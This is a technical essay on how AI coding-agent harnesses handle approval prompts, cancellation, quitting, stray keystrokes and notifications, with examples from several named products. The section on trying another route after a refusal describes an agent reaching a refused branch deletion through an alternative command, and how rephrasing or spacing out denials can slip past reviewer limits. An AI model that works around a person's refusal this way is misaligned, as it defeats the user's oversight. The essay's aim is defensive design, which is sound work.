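In `git add -p`, a command familiar to programmers, quitting skips the remaining changes but keeps those already accepted. Git divides the changes into pieces called hunks and asks whether to stage each one, meaning include it in the next commit. According to Git's manual, `q` means "quit; do not stage this hunk nor any of the remaining ones". If there are five hunks and the user answers `y`, `y` and `q`, git stages the first two and leaves the other three unstaged.

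In October 2025, git's developers agreed to apply the same rule to end-of-input, which a program receives when the user presses Ctrl+D or a file supplying the answers runs out. Previously, git could still show the first hunk of every remaining file, although no answer could arrive. Hamano (2025) accepted the change in *Re*, a message to git's mailing list, and noted that git would still stage the hunks already chosen.

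An agent is harder to stop cleanly. Staging a hunk is easy to reverse and affects nobody else, but A and B may already have run by the time the harness prompts the user about C, and their effects may be harder to undo or may reach other people. The model may also have written later calls that depend on C succeeding. For example, a fifth call telling the team that `old-login` was gone would send a false message if the user had refused C.

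### What the model receives

Rejecting a call, cancelling the turn, quitting the program and losing the connection should all leave C unapproved. They differ in what the model receives and what happens to the other calls.

| Event | What the model receives | Other pending calls |
|---|---|---|
| The user rejects C | A refusal in place of C's output, if the turn continues | Depends on the product |
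| The user cancels the turn | Nothing until the user's next message | Don't run |
| The user quits the program | Nothing unless somebody resumes the session | Don't run |
| The connection between editor and agent program fails | Nothing about C until the two reconnect or the agent program gives up | Should stay unapproved |

After a cancellation or a quit, the saved conversation contains tool calls without results. The harness should add a result for each one before sending the conversation to the model again. For a pending call, "Not run, because the user stopped the turn" is accurate. For a call that had already started, "interrupted, may have taken effect" is safer. If the user approves C and then stops it while git is contacting the server, the server may still delete the branch without the terminal showing a confirmation. The user, or the agent on resuming, can check with `git ls-remote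 --heads origin old-login`, which prints a line if the branch still exists.

### Refusing one call

In Codex's terminal, answering "No" triggers a decision called `Abort`, which refuses the request and clears the queue behind it, according to OpenOxide. A narrower decision, `Denied`, refuses only the one request. Under OpenAI's change #7101, an editor that connects to Codex can send `decline` for `Denied` or `cancel` for `Abort`. An editor's user can therefore refuse C and still let the agent run the tests, while a terminal user who answers "No" has to send a new message to restart the agent.

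When the user rejects one pending call, OpenCode also refuses every other pending call in the session so that the agent doesn't stall on further prompts, according to OpenOxide. In GitHub Copilot CLI, pressing Esc at a permission dialog denies only that request, and the agent continues without the denied tool.

When Inspect runs the tools itself, it handles each call separately, so rejecting C doesn't affect D. But when it reviews the replies of an agent that runs its own tools, one rejection discards every call in the reply. UK AISI explains that each discarded call gets a result, and the results for the calls that nobody rejected identify the one that was. The model can then propose the others again.

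The table shows what happens if the user refuses C while D is pending.

| Product and answer | What happens to D | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Codex terminal, No | Doesn't run, unless it has already started | The turn stops and the user can give new instructions |
| Codex through an editor, `decline` | Can still run | The turn continues |
| OpenCode, Reject | Refused too, if it is waiting for approval | The refusal can include a reason from the user |
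| Copilot CLI, Esc | Can still run | The agent continues without the denied tool |
| Inspect's own tools, Reject | Gets its own decision | The model receives the rejection and an explanation |
| Inspect with an agent that runs its own tools, Reject | Discarded, along with A and B | The model writes a new reply |
| Inspect, Terminate | Never runs | That part of the test ends |

In the second-last row's case, the log can mislead someone who reads it later. Inspect checks the calls in order and stops at the first rejection. If the operator approves A and B and then rejects C, the log records two approvals, but neither command has run. An investigator who took the approvals as proof of execution would wrongly conclude that B had deleted the user's branch. UK AISI cautions that an approval in such a log means only that Inspect permitted the call.

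For most agents, it seems best to drop the unapproved calls that follow a refusal and let the model propose them again. This adds a request but lets the model take the refusal into account. Keeping the later calls makes sense when they don't depend on the refused one, as with a batch of edits to separate files, but the harness usually can't detect whether they do.

### Cancelling from an editor

Cancelling a turn with an open prompt takes several messages, because the editor shows the prompt and the agent program holds the call. In version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol, cancelling while the earlier request number 12 is open could produce this sequence, again without the routine version field:

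```json
{"method": "session/cancel", "params": {"sessionId": "s1"}}

{"method": "$/cancel_request", "params": {"requestId": 12}}

{"id": 12, "result": {"outcome": {"outcome": "cancelled"}}}

{"method": "session/update",
 "params": {"sessionId": "s1",
   "update": {"sessionUpdate": "state_update",
              "state": "idle", "stopReason": "cancelled"}}}
```

When the editor sends `session/cancel`, the agent program must treat the turn's open permission requests as not approved, and it withdraws request 12. The editor closes the prompt and answers `cancelled`. Once the agent program has stopped the work and sent any remaining updates, it reports that the session is idle. If two prompts are open, the agent program withdraws each one separately.

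Version 1 makes the editor answer every open request with `cancelled`. In version 2, the page on the prompt lifecycle requires the agent program to withdraw each request, but Agent Client Protocol's *Cancellation* only recommends it. An editor that waits for the withdrawal could therefore leave a prompt on the screen after the work has been cancelled. The editor may answer `cancelled` without waiting if it knows that the request belongs to the cancelled work.

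Tools often raise an error when a program aborts them. The protocol requires the agent program to catch these errors and report `cancelled`, so the user doesn't see a failure message after choosing to cancel.

If the user approves C and immediately cancels it, the push may still start before the cancellation reaches the agent program. The protocol advises the editor to mark unfinished calls as cancelled straight away, but only temporarily, until the agent program sends their final status. The editor shouldn't tell the user that the branch is safe until that status arrives.

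Codex gives editors similar information. According to *Codex App Server*, OpenAI's guide to building custom interfaces to Codex, an interrupted turn ends with the status `interrupted`, and each command ends as `completed`, `failed` or `declined`. Codex also notifies the editor when it receives an answer to a request or clears the request, so the editor can remove the prompt.

The forum thread *ACP* describes a version of Cursor's agent, dated 27 February 2026, that reported rejected calls as `completed`. The person who replied acknowledged the fault and had shared it with the team, but the thread closed automatically 22 days after the last reply with no fix announced. If a false status led a user to believe that C had run, and they tried to restore the branch by force-pushing an old commit, they could discard commits that colleagues had added since.

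### Background work that keeps running

Cancelling doesn't necessarily stop everything the agent started. In version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol, the agent can report a list of background work, such as a development server, a file watcher or an independent subagent. `session/cancel` leaves everything on that list running, and permission requests from that work stay open.

This rule exists because a user who stops the agent from deleting branches probably wants to keep the server they are using to view the website. But if the main agent has handed the whole cleanup to a background subagent, cancelling the main turn leaves the prompt for deleting the branch open, and approving it still deletes the branch. The editor should label such a prompt with the task it belongs to, because the user may think they have just stopped that task.

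The editor can stop a listed process or tool call by sending a separate cancellation for that item, if the agent program supports one. It can also close the whole session with `session/close`, which, according to the Agent Client Protocol, cancels the turn, stops the session's background work and frees its resources.

Some agent programs don't report a list of background work. Under the protocol, a missing list means that it's unknown whether any is running, while an empty list means that none is. An editor that confuses the two could tell the user that everything has stopped when a script is still running. If the editor has a list, it can show the user what closing the session would stop.

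### Keys for leaving

OpenAI's *Exit and shutdown flow (tui)* (2026) distinguishes three operations in Codex. Interrupting cancels the current operation, shutting down asks the agent to clean up and waits for it to finish, and exiting closes the interface and ends the process. When a user quits, Codex is supposed to shut down before it exits. It also has an immediate exit, but OpenAI warns in the source code that this can drop work in progress and skip the cleanup.

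Until January 2026, a single Ctrl+C or Ctrl+D could close Codex. People often press those keys to dismiss a dialog or stop a command, so they sometimes quit by accident. Some ways of quitting also skipped cleanup. OpenAI then required two presses to quit.

An earlier change, OpenAI's *Fix approval workflow*, had already made Ctrl+C at an approval prompt refuse the command and empty the queue, with one more press to exit. Its code removes the queued requests without answering them. This is safe if the abort also ends the turn, because a task that loses its turn while waiting counts as denied. If a builder emptied the queue the same way but let the turn continue, the task behind D could wait forever for an answer.

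Codex has had other faults with these keys. OpenAI's *single control flow for both Esc and Ctrl+C* fixed a case in which Ctrl+D closed the whole program while an approval prompt was open and the message box was empty. In early 2026, Rose fixed a prompt that asks which folder to use when resuming a session. Pressing Ctrl+C there used to silently choose one of the folders, but now it exits. That prompt didn't approve commands, but the same mistake at an approval prompt could run C, so a key for leaving should never select an option.

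The help text also has to match what the keys do. According to fcoury-oai, who wrote the fix, Codex's shortcut list used a fixed label for Ctrl+C, although the key interrupts the agent during a turn and exits only when the agent is idle. A user who believed the label might hesitate to press Ctrl+C to stop a bad command.

Copilot CLI also stops the current operation when the user presses Ctrl+C once, and exits on a second press within two seconds if the message box is empty. GitHub says that Copilot finishes any file write already in progress, which avoids leaving a partial file, and abandons the remaining changes.

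The two editions of GitHub's documentation differ on what Ctrl+C does when messages are queued. According to one, a single press stops the agent and clears the queue. According to the other, each press removes one message, and the agent stops only after the queue is empty. Someone with three queued messages would then need four presses to stop a running command, although an emergency stop should take one press regardless of how many messages are queued.

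### When the input or the connection ends

Aider and git treat the end of input in opposite ways. According to OpenOxide, pressing Ctrl+D at an Aider prompt gives the default answer, so pressing it when Aider asks whether to run a shell command runs the command. The same could happen if a script supplying Aider's answers ran out of them, because later prompts would also receive the default.

This is a serious fault for an approval prompt, since the end of input means that nobody can answer. It also conflicts with the caution of Aider's `--yes-always` option, which refuses shell commands. Agents should copy Git's rule and treat end-of-input as a refusal of the current action and everything still waiting.

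A lost connection is harder to handle because each program has only the messages it received before the break. The Agent Client Protocol leaves the editor to detect that the agent program has disconnected. If the user closes the editor while C's prompt is open, the protocol recommends that the editor answer `cancelled` before closing. The editor can't do this if it crashes or the network fails, so the agent program needs its own rule. It should leave C unapproved and either stop the turn or wait for the editor to reconnect.

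After reconnecting, the editor shouldn't assume the agent is idle. In version 2, the agent program has to send its current state before it confirms the session has resumed. The editor can then show that the agent is still working or waiting.

The user's message can also get lost. If the connection fails just after the user sends "clean up old branches", the editor can't tell whether the agent received the request, and sending it again could start a second cleanup. The protocol has the editor attach a random key to each message and reuse that key when retrying, so the agent program can recognize a message it has already accepted. Agent programs may not keep every key indefinitely, so a retry could still repeat the request. If a repeat would matter and the editor can't rule it out, the protocol recommends telling the user that the request may already have run and letting them decide whether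 to resend it.

### Quitting at call C

Suppose the harness runs the branch calls one at a time. The user approves A and B, sees that C would delete the shared branch, and quits.

| Call | State after quitting | What the user may need to repair |
|---|---|---|
| A: `git fetch --prune` | Has run | Nothing |
| B: `git branch -d old-login` | Has run, so the branch is gone from the user's copy | To get it back, run `git branch old-login origin/old-login` |
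| C: `git push origin --delete old-login` | Never runs, so the server keeps the branch | Nothing |
| D: `npm test` | Never runs | Run the tests by hand if they matter |

The repair for B works because C never ran. The server still has the branch, and A has just updated the user's local marker for it. If C had run first, git would have removed that marker, and the user would have needed the commit identifier instead.

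This is the same outcome as `y`, `y`, `q` in `git add -p`. Quitting keeps the approved actions and refuses the rest. An automatic undo on quitting would be worse, because the user approved B and may still want that result. But the harness should list what has run before it exits, since the user may remember only that they stopped the cleanup. For this example, two lines would be enough:

```
Already done: fetched from origin; deleted your local branch old-login
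Not run: delete old-login from origin; npm test
```

A rollback feature may not repair B. Copilot CLI takes a snapshot of the workspace before each message, and the user can return to it by pressing Esc twice while the agent is idle. According to GitHub, this restores the files and the commit and branch that were checked out at the time. It may not recreate another branch that the agent deleted. GitHub also warns that going back reverses the user's own edits since the snapshot and deletes every file created after it. One git command would fix the problem without those losses. The snapshots also leave out files over 10 MB, and Copilot creates no snapshot for a step that changed more than 500 files.

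Quitting doesn't necessarily withdraw approvals either. OpenAI notes that a resumed Codex session keeps the original transcript, plan history and approvals. A user who quits because they regret a standing approval should remove it before resuming.

### Trying another route after a refusal

An agent that keeps working after a refusal may look for another way to reach the same goal. This is often useful. For example, if the user refuses a command that needs the internet, the agent may be able to find the answer in the project's files. But if the user refuses C, the agent could propose `git push origin :old-login`, which deletes the same branch.

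A user who answers "No" may object to deleting this branch today, to deleting anything on the server, or to the whole cleanup. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. They recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting an entire approach. They based this on what practitioners described and didn't test a prompt that offers both answers. In this example, "Skip this and continue" and "Stop, I want something different" would be clearer than a single "No".

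OpenAI says that when Codex's automatic reviewer refuses an action, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to seek the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask. Under that rule, the agent could not try the other spelling of C, but it could list the stale branches and leave the deletions to the user. The rule is sensible and would also suit refusals by a person.

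Because the instruction is only text for the model, products also set limits that the harness enforces:

| Product | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session | Normal prompts resume |
| Codex's Auto-review | Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in a turn | Codex interrupts the turn |
| Inspect, with an agent that runs its own tools | Three rejected replies in a row | That part of the test ends |
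| OpenCode | Three calls in a row to the same tool with identical input | OpenCode asks whether to continue |

OpenCode's limit catches an agent stuck in a loop, but a small change to the command avoids it, so the two spellings of C would count as different commands. Counting consecutive refusals works better against an agent that keeps rephrasing, though in Codex any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the count. The window of 50 reviews partly makes up for this. An agent denied on every fifth request would reach the limit of ten, but one denied on every sixth would have at most nine denials in any window and could continue indefinitely.

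Limits of this kind don't make the first workaround safe. If the reviewer denies `git push origin --delete old-login` and then fails to catch `git push origin :old-login`, the branch is deleted after a single denial. The limits mainly save time and reduce the number of attempts a fallible reviewer has to judge. For deletions on a server, a harness could be stricter and send every later attempt in the same turn to a person.

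Users also need a way to reverse a mistaken refusal. Codex keeps up to ten recent denials per conversation, and `/approve` lets the user choose one to retry. The approval covers only that exact action, which makes it hard to approve anything else in a hurry. The retry still goes through Auto-review, which can deny it again if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. This may surprise a user who has just typed `/approve`.

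### Testing a quit path

Builders can automate most of these tests. Rocha's *chore(server,tesst): cover multi-client prompt cancellation flows* added a 741-line test file to Crush, another terminal agent. The file covers cancellation from a second client, dropped connections, and messages that the agent accepts just as somebody cancels.

A simple test replaces A to D with four harmless tools that each write a line to a file when they run. The file then shows which calls ran, even if the interface reports something else.

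1. Approve A and B, then quit at C. The file should contain two lines, and it should still contain two a minute later.
2. Reject C and continue. Check that D does what the documentation promises, and that the model and the editor both receive a refusal for C.
3. Close the input at C's prompt, once with Ctrl+D and once by letting a script run out of answers. C should not run in either case.
4. Press every key for leaving while "Yes" is highlighted. None of them should approve C.
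5. Cancel with two prompts open. Both should disappear, and neither waiting task should remain.
6. Send an approval for C just before a cancellation, then just after it. The final status should match the file both times.
7. Kill the program, close the terminal window and disconnect the network, each in a separate run. After a restart, C should still be unapproved.
8. Start a background task and cancel the turn. The interface should show whether the task is still running, and closing the session should stop it.
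9. Resume the session. The model should receive accurate results for all four calls, and the harness should ask again before running C.

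## Keeping stray keystrokes from answering the prompt

Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and, while it works, starts typing the correction "leave the shared branches alone". Before the user finishes, an approval prompt for deleting a shared branch opens with "Yes" highlighted. The user presses Enter to send the correction but approves the deletion instead, and the harness deletes the branch.

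Stray keystrokes can answer a prompt because of keyboard focus, which determines which window or field receives the next keystroke. In an editor, a new prompt can take focus from the message box. A terminal agent receives every key typed in its window, so the harness has to route each one to either the message or the prompt. Enter is the most dangerous key because it ends nearly every message, but some prompts also accept a space, a digit or a letter.

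### Reports from Cursor and Claude Code

*1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code* describes how a Cursor user lost work this way in August 2025. The user was typing a message in version 1.5.5, built on 25 August, when the agent asked to check out files. The Enter meant for the message approved the request, and the user had to recreate the work. If this was git's checkout, it would have replaced the files with saved versions and discarded any changes since. The user says Cursor had fixed the same fault before, but it had come back. The reply asks for a video and doesn't mention a fix.

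Other users reported similar trouble that month. In *Composer hijacks focus*, about version 1.5.3, one user said that a prompt had twice taken focus while they were typing in the terminal, just as they pressed Enter. Another user wrote in *Agent pop-up conflicts with chat window input UX agonizing pain*, "I have ran a command unintentionally several times."

Within days, Cursor was instead moving focus to the open code file when a prompt opened, so the rest of the user's message went into the code. *Enter key short cut not working on macOS to run terminal command* combines several reports of this fault in versions 1.5.8 to 1.5.11, and *Text cursor constantly dragged into the open windows* also describes it. In an undated report, *Composer hijacks focus (backspaces are evil)*, the user was pressing Backspace when focus moved to the agent's proposed changes, and the key erased whole blocks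 of them. Undo restored the blocks, but the user couldn't tell how many times to press it.

Cursor's staff told users that version 1.6 would fix the focus problem, and in two threads they named 1.6.3. By October, users could apparently type in the message box again while a prompt was open, since the only complaint in *Cursor won't stay in place when editing message (IDE approval)* is that the text cursor kept jumping to the end of the message. But in 2026 a user of a 3.2.0 pre-release pressed Enter while searching the chat and approved a prompt that had just opened. In *ENTER for search interface conflicts with ENTER for agent approval dialog*, staff called this the same class of conflict as one the user had reported earlier, so Cursor seems to have fixed particular cases without removing the cause.

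Several people in the combined thread, however, were annoyed that Enter no longer approved commands, and *Enter key does not accept MCP tool call approval requests* is the same complaint about tools from outside servers. Letting Enter approve a call only when the user isn't typing something else could satisfy both these users and those who want protection from stray keystrokes.

SynapseAI's *VS Code* summarizes GitHub issue 37955, a similar report about Claude Code's VS Code extension. The permission dialog could take focus while the user was typing, and Enter, Space, 1 or 2 could then approve the action. If 2 selects the same option as in Claude Code's usual terminal prompt, a stray 2 could create a standing approval. The summary gives no version or date and doesn't mention a fix. Claude Code's removal of Y and N as default answers doesn't affect these four keys.

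The workaround in the summary is worse than the fault. It installs a hook that approves file edits and all shell commands except those containing `rm -rf` or `git push --force` before the dialog can open. Call C contains neither, so the hook would approve it every time unless a deny or ask rule covered it. The original fault approves C only when a keystroke lands at the wrong moment.

These reports show that the fault exists, but not how common it is, because none of them gives the number of prompts users answered correctly. Many of the Cursor complaints concern a few releases from the same two weeks, and the account of unintended commands appears in two threads. But some accidental approvals may go unreported because users never notice them when the command is harmless.

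### Half-typed messages that disappear

A prompt can also erase what the user was writing. A user of Google's Antigravity editor reports in *UI Bug* that version 2.1.1, built on 17 June 2026, cleared the message box whenever the agent asked for approval. ElAmir_Mansour describes the same problem in *Prompt text clears when a permission dialog appears*. The person who replied couldn't reproduce it and asked for the version and the kind of dialog. Neither thread announces a fix. Claude Code 1.0.18 fixed a related fault in which pasted text disappeared when a dialog opened, according to ClaudeLog's *claude code release notes*.

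The lost text may be what the agent needed to know. If the harness erases "leave the shared branches alone", the user has to answer the prompt for C and then retype the correction. A harness should save the draft before it opens a prompt and restore it afterwards, whatever the answer. It could also offer to send the draft as the reason for a refusal, which would work well here.

### The same fault in web browsers

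Browsers had this problem two decades earlier, and attackers could exploit it. Ruderman (2004), in *Race conditions in security dialogs*, described an attack that worked on Mozilla, Internet Explorer and Opera. A web page shows the word "only" and asks the visitor to type it to prove they are human. When the visitor types `n`, the page tries to install software, and the browser opens a "Yes"/"No" dialog. The `y` at the end then presses "Yes". In another version, the page persuades the visitor to double-click the spot where "Yes" is about to appear.

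Mozilla responded by disabling the install button for the first three seconds. In the blog version of *Race conditions in security dialogs*, Ruderman noted that experienced users were the most vulnerable, because they type and double-click faster than they react to something unexpected. Some of them set the delay to zero because they thought it was only there to make them read the dialog. One reader admitted making this mistake and suggested adding a line of text to explain the countdown. Another user reported the disabled button to Mozilla as a bug.

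Mozilla's developers later worked out more precise rules. aswan, in *Add delay before an action can be taken on a persistent notification*, passed on a colleague's advice in 2017:

- The delay should begin when the dialog appears, because the user can't react before then.
- It needs to apply only to the dangerous button, so refusing can work immediately.
- It should start again whenever the window regains focus.

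Another comment in the same discussion argued against a visible countdown because the delay should be over by the time a user has noticed a genuine prompt and moved to the button. The commenter thought the 500-millisecond delay then used for permission prompts was too short. Tenable's *CIS Mozilla Firefox 102 ESR v1.0.0 Windows Level1.audit* gives Firefox 102's default delay for security dialogs as 1,000 milliseconds and recommends 2,000.

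Restarting the delay was difficult. On OS X, the delay after a download dialog gained focus was too short, which Mozilla (2016) rated a moderate vulnerability and fixed in Firefox 44. In another bug, closing one install dialog and opening a second didn't restart the countdown. The 2017 fix initially failed on Linux, where Firefox handled the click on "Allow" before it registered that the window was active again.

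When an agent queues its prompts, pressing Enter to approve one may open the next in the same place with "Yes" highlighted. If the user presses Enter twice or holds it down too long, the extra keystroke approves the next prompt too. Each prompt in a queue therefore needs its own delay before it accepts input.

A hostile web page can time its dialog to the visitor's typing. An agent's prompts interrupt typing by chance, because the agent normally receives a message only after the user sends it. But people correcting an agent often type whole sentences, which gives a prompt more time to interrupt them than the single word or double-click that browser attacks relied on.

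### How much typing a delay absorbs

In typing speeds, a word usually means five characters, so someone typing 60 words a minute presses a key about every 200 milliseconds. In Ruderman's example, `y` comes two keys after `n`, or about 400 milliseconds later, so a half-second delay would be just long enough to block it.

The correction "leave the shared branches alone" has 31 characters, so at that speed the user presses Enter about 6.2 seconds after the first letter. If the prompt for C opens at a random moment during that time, the chance that a delay is still running when the user presses Enter is the length of the delay divided by 6.2 seconds. The table also gives the chance for a message of 100 characters, which takes 20 seconds.

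| Delay | Keys absorbed | Chance of catching Enter, 31 characters | Chance of catching Enter, 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 2 or 3 | 8% | 2.5% |
| 1 second | 5 | 16% | 5% |
| 3 seconds | 15 | 48% | 15% |

These figures assume the user keeps typing without noticing the prompt. Someone watching the screen would often stop in time, but someone looking at the keyboard or notes might not. If the prompt also accepts letters, the user may answer it long before pressing Enter.

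A short delay works much better when the prompt opens just as the user presses Enter. Cursor users who lost files or were interrupted in the terminal described this situation. The keystroke is already on its way, and a half-second delay is usually long enough to catch it. The delay has to be longer on a slow remote connection. If a signal takes 150 milliseconds in each direction, the round trip uses 300 of the 500 milliseconds, leaving the user only 200 to react.

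Users can also press a key before the prompt appears. The operating system stores typed characters until a program reads them, so if the harness is busy, an earlier Enter can answer the prompt as soon as it opens. On Linux and macOS, a terminal program can discard unread input by calling `tcflush`. This call doesn't clear keys the harness has already read into its own queue, so the harness should also ignore any keystroke it received before it drew the prompt.

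### Waiting for a pause in typing

A harness can wait until the user stops typing before it accepts an answer, instead of using a fixed delay. Klukas added this to the terminal agent Crush in *fix(permissions): ignore all keys briefly after dialog opens (#3055)*. When an approval prompt opens, Crush discards every keystroke until 200 milliseconds have passed without one. After 1.5 seconds the prompt accepts keys regardless, so a held-down key can't block it forever.

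The 200-millisecond pause is too short for ordinary typing because it equals the average gap between keys at 60 words a minute. Crush can therefore treat a slightly longer gap as the end of the message. The next letter then goes to the prompt, where `a` allows the call, `s` allows it for the session and `d` denies it. Suppose the prompt for C opens just after the user has typed "leave the". Crush discards the space that follows, but if the user then takes 200 milliseconds or more to press the next key, the `s` in "shared" approves the deletion of the shared branch.

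Faster typists reach the time limit instead. If a user types 120 words a minute, Crush discards about 14 keys and then passes the next one to the prompt, even though the user hasn't paused. This is intentional, since one of Klukas's tests checks that a key gets through after 1.5 seconds even in the middle of a burst.

Requiring a pause of about a second would cover most gaps in typing within a sentence, but not a longer stop to think. The time limit could apply only when all the discarded keys are the same, as when somebody holds a key down. Crush's method also has two smaller drawbacks. It discards Esc along with everything else, so a user who reacts quickly may have to refuse twice, and it doesn't put the discarded letters back into the message.

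A contributor to Cursor's forum suggested delaying the approval prompt until the user sends the message they are typing. This keeps their typing from answering the prompt by accident, but the agent sits idle while they write. If the user abandons a half-written message, the prompt may never appear, so the harness would at least have to show that an action is waiting for approval.

### Leaving focus in the message box

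The simplest protection is to keep the keyboard focus on the user's draft when a prompt appears. srothgan's *Changelog* (2026), for an unofficial terminal client for Claude Code, records this change in version 0.11.2 of 19 April. The user now presses Tab to move to the prompt. Since people rarely type Tab in a message, a stray sentence can't answer the prompt, however long the user takes to write it.

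The extra keypress is a minor inconvenience, and the harness can avoid it by focusing the prompt immediately when the message box is empty. A short delay is still useful then, because the user may be about to start a message or may have just sent one. In an editor, the rule has to cover every field where the user could be typing, including the terminal, the code and the search box, or it would not prevent the accident in Cursor 3.2.0.

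Another option is to require a key combination that people don't use when typing ordinary text. Version 0.11.3 of the same client, released the same day, replaced `y` and `n` with Ctrl+Y and Ctrl+N for approving and refusing a plan. Typing a letter no longer answers the prompt, but Ctrl+Y pastes text in many command-line shells, so a user who presses it out of habit could approve a plan. A builder should choose a combination that the message box doesn't already use.

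Pasted text can reach a terminal program as a rapid burst of characters, and a line break within it may look like Enter. According to srothgan, the client suppresses Enter during and just after a paste. An approval prompt should do the same.

Some security software has accepted only mouse clicks. A reader of Ruderman's post objected that this shuts out people who can't use a mouse. Requiring a click also wouldn't stop the double-click attack.

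| Defence | What can still get through | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Leave focus in a field that contains text | A key pressed when the field is empty | One more key to reach the prompt |
| Wait for a pause | Typing that resumes after the pause | The prompt becomes available later |
| Discard buffered input | Any key pressed after the prompt opens | Lost letters, unless the harness returns them to the draft |
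| Ignore approval keys briefly | The rest of a sentence | A short wait if the user answers quickly |
| Require a key combination | A shortcut the user knows from another program | Another shortcut to learn |
| Highlight "No" first | A digit or letter that approves directly | An extra key for each approval |

Leaving keyboard focus in the message box is the best starting point because it doesn't depend on how fast the user types. For C, the harness could show the command above the message box with the line "1 action waiting. Press Tab to answer." The user could then finish and send the correction without approving C, because sending a message doesn't answer the prompt. After the user presses Tab, the approval key could stay inactive for half a second to a second, while Esc would work immediately.

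Builders can test this by sending the correction to the program one key at a time while the prompt for C opens. They should repeat the test with the prompt opening after each letter in turn, with gaps of 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds between keys, and once with a pause of several seconds in the middle. C should never run, and the correction should arrive complete.

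## Getting a waiting prompt noticed

If keyboard focus stays in the message box, a stray Enter can't approve a pending tool call, but the user may not notice that the call is waiting. Suppose they type "clean up old branches", switch to another window and return 40 minutes later. If the agent stopped at its first approval prompt after ten seconds, it has been idle for nearly all of that time.

A large minority of users may not be watching when an approval prompt appears. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers reported watching an agent's output and intervening when needed, yet 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. The harness therefore has to detect whether the user is looking and alert them if they aren't.

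### How a terminal program learns that its window has focus

A terminal program has no access to the rest of the screen, but it can set the terminal to report changes of focus. It does this with escape sequences, short codes that begin with the escape character (ESC). The terminal acts on these codes instead of displaying them.

| Sequence | Direction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `ESC [ ? 1004 h` | Harness to terminal | Start reporting focus |
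| `ESC [ I` | Terminal to harness | The window has gained focus |
| `ESC [ O` | Terminal to harness | The window has lost focus |
| `ESC [ ? 1004 l` | Harness to terminal | Stop reporting focus |

Before it exits, the harness should send the sequence that turns focus tracking off. Otherwise, focus reports may appear as stray characters in the user's shell. In May 2026, terminfo-dev's *Focus tracking (DECSET 1004)* (2026) found that 11 of the 12 terminals it tested supported focus tracking.

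The harness may not know whether the terminal has focus until the first focus report arrives, and sometimes none arrives. According to a code comment published on docs.rs, another terminal agent receives no focus events from Apple's Terminal. It therefore treats the focus state as unknown and withholds its system notifications, because the user may still be reading earlier output.

Focus reports also arrive in the same stream as keystrokes. The fix *handle terminal focus events globally* describes a terminal agent that showed `[I` in its message box when the user clicked on the window during an approval prompt. The message box normally handled these reports but was inactive while the prompt was open, so the fix added a handler that is always active. Builders should test focus changes with a prompt open, because a program that mistook the first character of a report for the Esc key could refuse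 the call.

Even a correct focus report shows only whether the window has focus, not whether the user is looking at it. A terminal left in front keeps focus while the user is at lunch, and a user with two monitors may be reading a window that doesn't have focus. Combining focus with the time since the last keystroke gives a better guess.

### Bells, notifications, titles and hooks

A harness has four main ways to call for attention. The notification formats below come from the source code of docs.rs' *deepseek-tui 0.8.37*.

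| Signal | What the harness does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bell | Sends one character, BEL, which makes the terminal beep or flash | Some terminals mute it, and it doesn't identify the session |
| Desktop notification | Sends `ESC ] 9 ; message BEL`, or a different sequence for Kitty or Ghostty | The terminal must support the format, and the operating system must allow the notification |
| Window or tab title | Sends `ESC ] 0 ; title BEL` | It is silent and easy to overlook |
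| Hook | Runs a program that plays a sound or sends a phone alert | The user has to set it up |

A notification should identify the project and the action, as in "shop: delete a branch on the server?", so the user can decide whether to come back now. The harness has to remove control characters from the text first, because a BEL character inside a command would end the notification early and send the rest to the terminal. It should also leave out the full command if it might contain a password, since notifications can appear on a locked screen.

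### What Claude Code, Codex and VS Code send

In a terminal session, Claude Code uses typing to judge whether the user is away. According to Anthropic, it sends a notification once a prompt is open and the user hasn't typed for about six seconds. Each keystroke postpones the notification, so someone who is still typing isn't alerted to a prompt on the same screen. In the VS Code extension and Claude Desktop, the notification hook runs about six seconds after the request, even if the user is typing, unless somebody answers first.

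Whether Claude Code alerts the user to a waiting prompt depends on the terminal. By default, it sends desktop notifications in Ghostty, Kitty and iTerm2, though iTerm2 displays them only after the user turns on its alerts. In Apple's Terminal it sends a silent bell at most, and in other terminals it sends nothing. According to Anthropic, setting `preferredNotifChannel` to `terminal_bell` makes it ring the bell in any terminal. A bell would be a better default than nothing, because new users won't know there is an alert to turn on.

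In tmux, a program that divides one terminal into several windows and panes, Anthropic's sample configuration forwards notifications from visible panes but not from panes in windows the user isn't viewing. Users are most likely to miss prompts in those hidden panes. A hook can get around this by running a separate program that doesn't rely on the terminal.

Claude Code's `Notification` hook runs even when the user has turned desktop notifications off. In Anthropic's example, the hook receives only the message "Claude needs your permission", without the command. The `PermissionRequest` hook runs immediately, but it can also answer the prompt, so a script meant only to play a sound must not return a decision. Users should test their hooks, because Anthropic's sample for macOS sends notifications through Script Editor and, according to Anthropic, fails silently if that app lacks permission to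 show them.

Codex can send a desktop notification or ring the terminal bell. Since January 2026, its `auto` setting tries to detect whether the terminal supports desktop notifications and uses the bell if it doesn't. *Agent IDE*, a copy of Codex's code, records this change. Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, lists two conditions for these alerts, `unfocused` and `always`. With `unfocused`, a user who leaves the desk while the Codex window is in focus gets no alert, so `always` is safer for anyone who walks away during long tasks.

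Codex can also run an external program through its `notify` setting. In April, Vaughan (2026) reported in *The Codex CLI Notification Pipeline* that Codex ran the program only when a turn finished. A user who had connected it to their phone would learn that the agent was done, but not that it was waiting for approval. The built-in alerts cover both events.

VS Code shows a system notification when a chat session needs the user's input, but by default only if its window isn't focused. Microsoft's *AI settings reference* also lists `always` and `off`. With the default, a user who is in VS Code but looking at something else gets no system notification. Cursor, which is based on VS Code, has the same problem. According to a reply in the forum thread *[macOS] No alert when agent requires user input*, a user working in another agent's tab sees only an orange dot on the waiting agent's tab. Cursor's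 system notifications are also off by default, and the reply says that updates sometimes reset the setting.

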